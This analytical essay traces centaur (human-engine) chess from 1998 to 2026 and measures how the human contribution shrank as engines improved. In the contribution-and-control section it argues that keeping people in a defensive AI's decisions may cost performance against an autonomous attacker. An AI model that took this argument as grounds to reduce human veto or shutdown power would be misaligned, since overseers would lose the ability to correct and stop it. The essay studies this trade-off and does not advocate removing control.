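# Centaur Chess and the Shrinking Human Contribution to Human-Machine Teams

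## Chess engines, human-engine teams and the question they raise

Centaur chess is played by teams of one or more people and one or more chess engines (programs that choose moves by themselves), with a person making the final choice. Such a team is called a centaur. The world champion Garry Kasparov brought this kind of play into top-level competition in 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. For some years afterwards, human-engine teams were at least as strong as the best engines on their own. As the engines improved further, the advantage of having a person on the team faded.

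Chess is a narrow field, but a convenient one for studying what a person adds to a capable machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in their survey of recent chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, that few fields combine a formal structure, long human expertise, machines far stronger than any person, and decisions whose quality outsiders can check. In medicine or war, by contrast, people can argue for years over whether a decision was good.

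### How an engine chooses a move

An engine's work consists of evaluation and search. Evaluation turns a position into a number that estimates how well each side stands. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the traditional method, in which the program counts material in hundredths of a pawn (a rook is worth about 500, a queen between 850 and 1,000) and then adjusts the total for factors such as piece mobility and king safety. Stockfish, a free engine maintained by volunteers, now evaluates positions with a neural network. Its developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions.

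Search applies the evaluation to positions some moves ahead, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +0.5 and −0.2 to White. After B, the replies lead to +0.1 and +0.3. Black would answer A with the reply worth −0.2 and B with the reply worth +0.1, so the engine plays B, even though A could lead to the highest-valued position. If the engine examines B first and then finds the −0.2 reply to A, it can save time by dropping A without examining Black's other reply, since A is already worse than B.

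Even with that shortcut, the number of positions grows very fast. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a typical later position offers 30 to 40. According to the Stockfish FAQ, an engine that examined every move would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), even at millions of positions a second. Strong engines therefore use rules of thumb to discard most branches and search a few promising ones much deeper. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1, released in 2022, considered about 1.5 moves per half-move. As a result, the engine sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a complete search would have found sooner.

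So an engine's move is a very good estimate. It is proven best only when so few pieces remain that computers have tabulated perfect play, up to seven in the tables Regan describes. In principle, a human partner could spot something the search discarded. Whether a person can do this often enough to matter has to be tested, and the answer has changed as the engines have.

### How strong engines are

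Players and engines carry Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength that rise when a player scores better than expected and fall when the player scores worse. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, about 0.76. The favourite should score about 76 points in 100 games. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, about 0.99. The weaker player can then expect about one point from 100 games, for instance from two draws. The curve is idealised, and Regan notes that players with a 200-point lead score a little under 75% in practice, but he judges the system reasonably reliable for projections.

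Magnus Carlsen is still the highest-ranked human player. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), he had a rating of 2804 from FIDE, the international chess federation, in December 2026. That is his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are both only 12 points behind. Carlsen's peak was 2882, in 2014.

Engines are hard to place on the same rating scale as human players. The last major match between a leading player and an engine took place in 2006, when a program on a commercially available computer beat the then world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Since then engines have earned their ratings mostly against one another. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Graham Banks, 2026), which reports results from a group of volunteer testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another. Both lists use shuffled starting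 positions. The 264-point difference comes from the format and the pool of opponents, which is a good reason not to subtract Carlsen's rating from either.

The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale now, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. TechSpot nevertheless gives a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak, without explaining how it was derived. With a gap of 800 points, the best human would score one point in a hundred games, and with a gap of 1,000, about a third of a point. The difference matters little to a person who hopes to correct the engine's moves. The gap is still widening, as Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points on its predecessor in the developers' own tests.

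Draws complicate all such measurements. Games between leading engines of similar strength now almost always end in a draw when they start from balanced openings. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Although this is a convincing victory, the winner's score of 58.5 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points. A person who slightly helped or harmed a strong engine might therefore barely change the results.

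### Three ways of playing with engines

In advanced chess, the format played in 1998, each player consults an engine during the game. In freestyle chess, any mix of people and engines may enter, so one side might be several amateurs with several programs and the other a single engine. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines.

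"Freestyle" here has its older meaning of chess that allows human-engine teams. Carlsen and others now use the word for a format with randomised starting positions.

The human member's role depends on the format. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe advanced chess as one player using engines to extend their own analysis, and freestyle as the coordination of several people and programs. A correspondence player can spend an evening testing the engine's first choice against its second, but a player in a live timed game cannot. These differences matter for the tournaments of 1998 to 2008, in which teams beat engines, and wherever a person has to check a machine's decision before it takes effect.

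### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a team is "better" depends on what one compares it with. Let P(human), P(machine) and P(team) stand for the performance of each on the same task. Then

augmentation = P(team) − P(human)

synergy = P(team) − max(P(human), P(machine))

Augmentation is how much better the team performs than the person alone. Synergy is how much better the team performs than either the person or the machine alone, whichever is better, and it can be negative. Ciancarini and Pareschi give formulas for both, following a distinction that *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied to 106 experiments.

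One study they discuss shows that augmentation can be positive while synergy is negative. Participants had to pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system's predictions. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Augmentation was 14 percentage points, but synergy was minus 4 because the team was less accurate than the AI alone. The same researchers also ran a task with images of birds, using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

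Suppose a grandmaster rated 2800 works with an engine rated 3600, and the team plays at 3550. Augmentation, the team's gain over the human alone, is 750 points. Synergy, its gain over the stronger of the two alone, is minus 50. The engine playing alone would score about 57 points on average in 100 games against the team.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers and found positive augmentation with negative synergy on average, as in chess. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI working alone, which is needed to calculate synergy. A report that some group "did better with AI" therefore nearly always describes augmentation.

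### Contribution and control

For a person deciding whether to stay in the team, the more useful quantity is the human contribution, which is how much better the team performs because a person is in it. In the simplest case this is P(team) − P(machine). It was 17 points for the birds and minus 4 for the hotel reviews. Once the machine is the stronger member, human contribution and synergy are the same number, so they are easy to confuse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes them by splitting synergy into two conditions for yes-or-no decisions. The final decision must be right more often than the person's own judgment and more often than the machine's, and only the comparison with the machine measures the human contribution.

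A person may contribute somewhere other than at the board. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when a machine is far better at a given decision, a person has ever fewer chances to improve its choices but just as many chances to make them worse. They call a person in that position an "asymmetric error channel", but argue that the same person can still be valuable in setting objectives, selecting tools or handling exceptions. If a player chose the engine and tuned its settings, the performance of the engine "alone" already includes some of the player's work, so subtracting it from the team's performance understates the human contribution.

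Human control is the power of people to set, limit, veto or stop what the machine does, whether or not this improves performance. It is separate from human contribution. A centaur player who accepts every one of the engine's suggestions contributes nothing to the moves but keeps full control, because the player could have refused any of them. Someone who spends a month tuning an engine and then enters it in an event where nobody may touch it has contributed a good deal but has no control once play begins.

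People can want control for reasons that task performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that legal, ethical or safety considerations sometimes rule out full automation, and that an AI system may not align with human values. In those cases they think it makes sense to measure augmentation, since using the machine alone is not an option. The issue hardly arises in chess, where the rules fix the goal and nobody minds how an engine wins. Elsewhere a machine may excel at the task as its makers defined it and still do something that the people it serves would have forbidden.

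The issue is especially serious for defensive AI, meaning an AI system that protects people, networks or territory against attack. The people it protects may insist that someone be able to withhold approval or switch the system off, while the attacker may use an autonomous opponent, an AI system that acts without human approval of its decisions. If other human-machine teams follow the pattern in chess, the human contribution will shrink to nothing as machines improve, and may turn negative. A defender who keeps people in the decision for the sake of control would then perform worse than the machine alone, and the attacker would avoid this disadvantage. If people stop improving a machine's decisions, does a defensive AI kept under human control lose to an opponent that has no such control?

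If the human contribution is negative, its size still matters. Against an otherwise equal machine, a control arrangement that lowered a machine's rating by 50 Elo points would leave it with an expected score of 0.43. A reduction of 200 points would leave 0.24, and a reduction of 800 would leave 0.01. A person who holds a veto and seldom uses it need not lower the rating as much as a person who decides every move afresh. The argument also assumes that the two machines are otherwise equal. The rules of chess guarantee equal pieces but not equal engines, and nothing guarantees that an attacker and a defender have equal machines.

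## How human-engine teams beat engines, 1998 to 2008

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, two of the world's best players, played a six-game match in León, Spain, in which each could consult the engine Fritz 5. Each player had an hour per game, and in two of the games they could also search a database of past games. According to The Independent (1998), Topalov won the first game and Kasparov the second and fourth, which put Kasparov ahead 2.5–1.5 after four. Topalov made up the difference in the last two games to tie the match 3–3, and Kasparov won a five-minute play-off. A columnist in The Independent called the match an "utterly futile exercise", but León continued to hold such events. Viswanathan Anand won the next three, and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002.

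The match could not show whether a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) and an engine play better together than the engine does alone, because both sides in every game were human-engine teams. Testing that requires an engine playing alone, either as the team's opponent or as another entrant in the same tournament.

Arno Nickel, a German correspondence player, played against Hydra, a chess machine in Abu Dhabi that ran on special-purpose chips and evaluated about 150 million positions a second. In June 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess peaked at 2128, hundreds of points below Adams's. But Nickel had other programs to consult and months to use them, and he won both games of a correspondence match against an older version of Hydra. A third game, against the version that had beaten Adams, took five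 months and ended in a draw in December 2005.

Augmentation was clearly large, since Nickel, rated 2128, would have had almost no chance against Hydra on his own. Synergy is harder to judge because nobody tested his programs against Hydra without him, so it is unclear from the three games how much he contributed and how much came from months of calculation.

### The first freestyle tournament

The PAL Group, the Abu Dhabi company behind Hydra, also sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, usually called the PAL/CSS events. It staged them with the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* on ChessBase's internet chess server. Anyone could enter under a pseudonym and use any kind of help.

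The first Freestyle tournament began with a qualifier for 48 entrants, eleven of whom joined titled players and strong computers in the main event. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that a 16-processor version of Hydra playing by itself scored 3.5 out of 8, and a 32-processor version with a person intervening scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals. The Hydra team blamed the second result partly on software it had installed two days earlier and not fully tested, so the half-point difference is not evidence of how much the person contributed. An unknown entry called ZackS scored 6.5, a point ahead of everyone else.

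ZackS reached the final from a last four in which the other three semifinalists were grandmasters. A few days before the final was played, ChessBase had tentatively concluded that the strongest chess-playing entity in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. ZackS then won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600.

The team turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator with a degree in statistics, was rated just under 1400. These are ordinary club ratings, and without computers either player could have expected at best a point or so from a hundred games against a grandmaster. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*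 (2005), Kasparov denied it and added that the rules would have allowed it anyway.

### How ZackS worked

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three home computers, none with more than 512 megabytes of memory. They mainly used two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally two others. Their opponents could buy the same programs, and many had faster machines.

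The pair did much of their work before the games. They chose openings from their own repertoire, checked them against databases of past games, and tested ideas by letting engines play them out. Stephen had run more than 10,000 engine games on the server. This gave them prepared positions and taught them how each program tended to evaluate particular kinds of position.

During a game the two players first drew up a short list of moves, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience and the engines' consensus. They then split the list and analysed different lines on different machines. When one of them found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly Shredder's against Fritz's. Where the evaluations differed, the players had to decide which engine to trust, and their knowledge of the engines' tendencies helped.

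The players also claimed they could get past the "horizon effect", in which an engine misses a disaster that lies just beyond its search depth. A person can do this by playing a line forward on the board and starting a new search from the later position. This takes time, so in a one-hour game the players had to choose which lines to check this way.

The third game of the final shows the method at work. The first two games had been drawn, and Dobrov had handled ZackS's main opening well in the first. With White again, the pair switched to a reserve opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games. At move 7 they chose a more common move than his usual one, correctly guessing that Dobrov would follow the main line without stopping to think. Stephen's preparation lasted until move 17 and included an attacking pawn move he had found in a correspondence game, although opening books rated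 the position as fine for Black. By move 16 ZackS had more time than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left.

At move 23 nearly every engine's first choice was a quiet pawn move. ZackS moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his central pawns. This was an override, in which a person replaces the machine's choice with another. The team used the time it had saved in the opening to find out which plans worked. A few moves later Fritz 8 still rated the position slightly better for Black, but by move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White, and Dobrov eventually resigned.

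The example is suggestive but weak evidence. Stephen wrote the account after winning, and nobody knows whether the engines' pawn move, which ZackS played one turn later, would have won just as easily. The same report describes the method failing. In an earlier match, the pair learned whom they were playing only minutes before the start and had no time to prepare. They could not work out a complex position within the time limit and nearly lost. In the next game they had an advantage, but they argued over how to continue and lost that advantage.

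They also could not repeat the success. *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006) includes a game from the second event in which Stephen, already out of contention, let Shredder play by itself with an opening book he had prepared, and it lost to a centaur.

### The second event and its disputed winner

For the second tournament, in spring 2006, the organisers cut the thinking time to 45 minutes a side plus five seconds a move. Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counted 146 entrants. Nearly 100 played as centaurs, 24 let an engine play without intervening, and 25 switched between the two. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, won the main stage with 7.5 out of 8 by letting the engine Rybka play by itself on one ordinary PC.

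Four of the eight finalists were pure engines. At this speed, about one in six of the engines that entered reached the final, compared with about one in 25 of the centaurs.

An entry called Zor-Champ won the final, running on Hydra, which by then had 64 processors. Later papers count all eight PAL/CSS events as victories for human-engine teams, and a ChessBase summary that accompanies Nickel's article on the best games calls Zor-Champ a "team", though one "driven by the program Hydra". Nickel's report before the final, however, implies that Zor-Champ was a pure engine. It names three of the pure engines and describes four other finalists as centaurs, so only Zor-Champ could be the fourth engine. Hydra's developers had also used the name in 2005 for the machine that played without human involvement, and a games database lists the player as *Zor Champ (Computer)*.

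There is some evidence that a person was involved with Zor-Champ. *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* (Nickel, 2006) distinguished Zor-Champ from the stand-alone engines in the third tournament and mentioned a private website on which the player posed as a keen freestyle fan. Somebody clearly ran the entry, but it is unknown whether that person ever changed one of Hydra's moves in the second event, and the evidence favours an engine playing alone. A cautious count is therefore seven team victories out of eight.

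| Event | Winner | People and engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, June 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with several commercial engines |
| 2nd, April 2006 | Zor-Champ | Hydra, probably without human intervention |
| 3rd, July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich's team, with Rybka |
| 4th, October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
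| 6th, June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7th, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| 8th, 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio |

### More time for the people

The organisers restored the longer time limit of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move for the third event, to give the human players more time to analyse. About 30 engines entered alone, and none reached the final. Three got to the tie-breaks, and Nickel thought a different outcome had been equally possible.

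The two events suggest that the human contribution depended on how much time players had. A person needs minutes to check several lines, compare two programs and decide, whereas an engine does not. But the comparison is not clean, because the organisers also changed the tie-breaks. In the second event they settled ties with very fast games, which favoured engines, and in the third they used the full time limit.

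Adding people did not automatically help. Nickel entered the third event with a partner, Silvo Lahtela, and they lost in the tie-breaks. He concluded that a team outperforms a single player only if it is well organised and divides the tasks strictly. Kasparov later drew a similar lesson about process from ZackS's victory.

Engines were still strong opponents at the longer time limit. In the sixth tournament, in 2007, Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing by itself, came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) but sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the tournament with his wife Iweta, an international master (the title below grandmaster) and an expert on one of the main defences (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich had an unusual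 advantage for a human team member because he knew better than anyone where his engine went wrong.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

Luck has a large effect on the results of tournaments of seven or eight rounds, so *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compared the quality of the moves instead. Regan took 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each with at least 100 moves, and 849 by engines from the same years, half from computer championships and half from matches staged by the testing group CEGT. He used Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to analyse every game.

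Regan used two main measures. The first, move-matching, is the percentage of moves that agree with the analysing engine's first choice. The second is average error. If Stockfish values its own choice at +0.50 and the move played at +0.30, the error on that move is 0.20, or a fifth of a pawn.

Ranked by move-matching, the freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were the same size, so equal quality would have given the freestyle entries about half. Ranked by average error, they took slightly less than half, whether or not Regan scaled the errors to allow for lopsided positions, where all players make larger errors. The engines did well on error because of the CEGT matches.

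The two results can both be true because agreement with the engine depends on the position as well as the player. When an opponent captures a queen and only one recapture is possible, a beginner and an engine will both find it. In a quiet position with four moves of nearly equal value, an excellent player may pick a different move from the engine and lose almost nothing. A player who reaches many positions with one obvious move will match the engine often without being better at choosing moves.

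Even with engines advising them, people steered games towards an early crisis, whereas engines playing alone kept more options open. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) modelled how often a player of fixed strength, rated 3050, would choose the analysing engine's preferred move. The figure was 65.0% for positions from three PAL/CSS finals and 59.5% for positions from engine-only games. Because the model holds skill constant, this 5.5-point gap comes entirely from the positions. It shrank to 3.5 points when they excluded everything after move 60.

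So the 85 places out of 100 are partly evidence of style. Average error is a closer measure of strength, but it also has faults. Regan's analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds a move, much less than the players had, so a move that a team had correctly preferred after long study could count as a mistake. He argues that the method still picks up overall quality, much as a coarse net can show which of two bodies of water is denser with particles. The CEGT engines also had more thinking time than the freestyle entrants. And Regan used the whole PAL/CSS record, which includes engines that people had entered without intervening, so he compared teams with engines only roughly.

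Regan and colleagues also estimated ratings from the quality of play, and by that measure the teams were stronger. They compared 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth tournaments with 84 games among seven of the strongest engines that freestyle players were using at the time. The estimated rating was 3106 for the finalists and 2985 for the engines, a lead of 121 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67 points from 100 games. When moves after move 60 were excluded, the estimates were 3112 and 3056. That 56-point lead corresponds to about 58 points from 100 games, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

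Even the smaller figure may overstate what the people added. The CEGT engines each ran on a single processor core of a standard PC, while freestyle entrants could use any hardware they liked. The finalists had also qualified from a large field, and one 2007 finalist, Mission Control, had no person choosing its moves. The estimates suggest that the best freestyle entries played better than the best engines on ordinary computers, but not how much of that advantage came from human judgment and how much from faster machines.

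### Which human skills counted

Skill at ordinary chess was not the main thing people added to human-engine teams. Only two of about thirty titled players qualified for the second final, and in the third event Krishnan Sasikiran, a grandmaster rated 2692, lost three games.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that ordinary chess skill stopped predicting success once engines took part. They argue that the engine replaces the abilities that used to separate strong players from weak ones, and that new abilities in working with the machine become valuable. The study explains why some teams did better than others, but it does not test whether a team does better than its engine.

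The result fits what ZackS described. Stephen and Cramton could not outplay a grandmaster, but over thousands of games they had learned which program to distrust in which kind of position. This helped because the engines of 2005 had weaknesses that a club player could learn and had time to work around during a game.

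## How engines caught up, 2008 to 2026

After the last PAL/CSS tournament in 2008, freestyle chess continued in smaller events on a few internet servers. One of them, InfinityChess, held the next large tournament, the Freestyle Battle, from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players played each other once for $20,000 in prizes, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose to play as centaurs or to let an engine play alone with an opening book they had prepared.

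### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

Arno Nickel, who directed the event, counted the games between centaurs and pure engines separately, so the comparison does not depend on who won the tournament. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports 96 such games after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59. Their score of 53.5 to 42.5 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 40 points.

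The true lead was probably smaller, because the centaurs had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with an equal share of each colour they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points. Luck may also have helped them. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, the 37 decisive games would have split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

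The centaurs' lead also depended on the opponent. They won four, lost four and drew 22 of their 30 games against Cryptic, a private engine running on very powerful hardware and sponsored by Zor-Champ, which had won the second PAL/CSS event. Their whole advantage came from the 66 games against Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo, the three engines that most entrants used.

Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their edge came mainly from gaining an advantage in the opening and exploiting it, and that the edge almost vanished when they gained no such advantage. A person can do much of that work before the game starts, as ZackS had done in 2005.

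During play, a person could still help the engines by choosing which moves they analyzed. In a ninth-round game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes had a queen check that would have won. Several engines rated it as roughly a draw, because the win required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. Günes trusted them and exchanged into a drawn ending. In tests afterwards, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. When the tester played the obvious next moves, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute. ZackS had used the same trick against the horizon effect. By 2014, it saved Stockfish about two and a half minutes in this position.

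Human errors also decided some games. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, one of the participants, listed five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. Two of the blunders were mouse slips, and one was a wrongly entered move that allowed checkmate. An engine bug decided the fourth game, and in the fifth a player lost a position that is a draw according to endgame tables.

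Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand was a team of four, while Maximus was one man, Alvin Alcala, who ran three engines partly on server-grade machines, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*. About five in six entries were centaurs, so a centaur was likely to win even if the humans added nothing.

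### Grandmasters with an older engine

In the summer of 2014, chess enthusiasts Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson arranged matches to find out whether a grandmaster could make up for a weaker engine. In July, grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of the 2008 engine Rybka 3. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, gave Stockfish's rating as 3290 and Rybka's as roughly 3050. Naroditsky and Rybka scored 0.5 points, less than the roughly 0.8 expected from Rybka alone at that rating gap.

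Naroditsky overrode Rybka several times, with mixed results. In the first game he rejected a pawn capture that would have given him some counterplay, and in the third he rejected a sound knight exchange and soon had a losing position. In the second game he chose a different capture from the one Rybka recommended, and later analysis confirmed his choice. He then held a level position until he grew tired and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly ranked first. His only draw came in a game where he played an opening he knew well, despite Rybka's recommendation. The pawns became locked, and Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth for 50 moves without breaking through.

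Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played Stockfish in August under similar conditions. Mike Klein reported in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Nakamura, assisted by Rybka, drew one game and lost the other after 147 moves. At move 115 of the loss, he opened a closed position that looked safe because Rybka's analysis showed a threat. He then played two more games without an engine but with an extra pawn, and again drew one and lost one.

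With Rybka's help, the two grandmasters scored a combined one point in six games against Stockfish. Based on the ratings, Rybka alone would have been expected to score about 1.3, so there is no sign that they improved on it, although six games are far too few to rule out a modest gain. Nakamura's Rybka ran on a 2008 laptop against a much faster computer, but Stockfish played without an opening book or endgame tables. Neither match tested synergy directly by having a grandmaster with Stockfish play Stockfish alone.

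### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

InfinityChess held another $20,000 tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, in April and May 2017. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best centaur, a German playing under the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the mix of entrants had reversed since 2014. According to a forum thread, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, 60 entrants had signed up before the start, and only about a third were freestylers. With that mix, engines would have taken both top places more than 40% of the time even if all the entrants had been equally strong. Late in the event, Zor had 7.5 points from 12 games, nine of them draws, and a centaur was half a point behind. The participant who compiled those figures warned that the server's labels for centaurs and engines might be wrong.

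The 2017 standings are therefore about as consistent with teams and engines being equally strong as with engines having a small lead. They are hard to reconcile with the kind of lead that teams seemed to have ten years earlier.

### What changed in the engines

In March 2013, Houdini 3 topped one of the rating lists kept by the volunteer testing group CCRL, with a rating of 3320 (Hair, 2013, *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*). In May 2026, CCRL rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 (CCRL, 2026). The testers changed their time limits and reference computer in between, so the 472-point gap is only a rough guide. Taken at face value, it means that the newer engine would score about 94 points in 100 games against the older one.

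Engines improved partly by searching deeper, thanks to faster computers and better rules for discarding branches. A person who plays a line forward on the board helps only if the engine would not have reached the position in time by itself, and each increase in depth leaves fewer such lines. Nickel noticed in 2014 that ordinary computers were correctly handling positions that had once needed much stronger hardware. He saw this as one reason draws were increasing.

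Neural networks then improved evaluation, where engines had been weaker. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it convincingly beat a champion program in each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, and used its network to choose which lines to examine.

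Some correspondence players doubted the result. Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, thought that DeepMind had arranged the match in AlphaZero's favour, and said that AlphaZero would never beat him in a correspondence game if he had his engines. In the same interview, *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), he predicted that Leela, a free engine built on the same principle as AlphaZero, would not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Leela soon overtook Komodo and Houdini, two of the strongest conventional engines. Chessdom reported that it finished ahead of both in the fourteenth season of the main engine championship and lost the final to Stockfish by one point.

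Stockfish adopted its own small neural network in 2020. The network's first layer adds up contributions from the pieces on the board. After a move, the program updates only the few terms that the move affects, so evaluation stays fast enough for a very deep search. Networks let engines judge positions that stay quiet for many moves, where people had been most useful.

Endgame tables also removed the human advantage in judging simple endings. Earlier engines often steered into endings that an experienced player knew were drawn, because they valued an extra pawn. An engine that consults the tables during its search can determine the result of a simple ending long before the game reaches it.

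### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players had the best chance of keeping an edge, because they could spend days on a move. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, gives two examples of how he did it before neural engines became common in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, Edwards reached a position in which a well-known opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time agreed because White would be a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting ending was a draw, since Black could blockade the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and reached a different ending that he judged to be winning. He needed another 56 moves to win it, far more than the engines could search.

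The other example is Edwards's 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards had found a new twelfth move before the game began. People and engines had overlooked it because it seemed to lose a piece at low depth. Its point becomes clear only at move 16, when a bishop takes a pawn beside the black king. Edwards calls the move human-inspired and computer-confirmed. In both games the person proposed an idea, and in the second the engine checked it. Proposing an idea is a more modest role than choosing better moves than the engine throughout the game.

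These are a winner's own examples, and nobody ran a matching engine alone from the same positions. When Edwards used neural engines to check the older correspondence games he was proudest of, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

In the 32nd final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, Edwards won two games and drew 14. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of the opponents he beat apparently made a clerical error when entering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Leaving those cases aside, the magazine found one ordinary win in the other 120 games. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the games he drew.

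That game was against Sergey Osipov. Edwards chose an opening that fixed the pawns and left him free to manoeuvre behind them, hoping to find a plan too long for an engine to calculate. He needed 37 moves to induce one pawn advance. Inducing another would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried another route and drew. Edwards thinks such manoeuvring may be the main hope left for human players.

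Winning margins were much larger in older events. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more. By 2023, Edwards wrote, strong events regularly finished without a single win, and the international federation was considering a new tie-break to encourage more competitive play.

Randomised starting positions do not guarantee clearer results. The final of a correspondence world cup played from such positions ended in June 2026 after almost four years, and the organisers needed an extra tie-break that favoured the lower-rated player. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) adds that several players forfeited games on time, which significantly distorted the standings.

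### Why draws hide the human contribution

A player can have a slightly worse position for a whole game and still draw, so when almost every game is drawn, the results barely reflect small differences in move quality.

If one game in a hundred has a winner, a player who wins every such game scores 50.5%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of less than four points. If a skilled player with an engine wins 2% of games and someone who copies the engine's first choice wins 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 games from each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, whereas Edwards played 16 games in a final that lasted more than two years.

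Draws also hide slight harm, and no engine played alone in the finals for comparison. A long run of draws is therefore equally consistent with the person helping a little, having no effect or doing slight harm. If real attacks resembled drawn games, this uncertainty would matter less to a defender who only needs to avoid losing.

Engine testers reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced openings that give one side a real chance to win. The rating list *infinity-playchess 2019* (2019) reports 79% draws in 20,965 ordinary engine games, most of them fast. Its compiler named a very strong opening book and fast hardware as the two main factors behind a high rating. People still prepared the books but had no part in choosing moves once the game left the book.

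### Dating the end of the edge

Estimates of how long human-machine teams stayed ahead of engines vary by a factor of two. The essayist Gwern Branwen put it at "barely a decade" in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. Coey (2026) dates the period from 2005 to around 2014. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 15 to 20 years.

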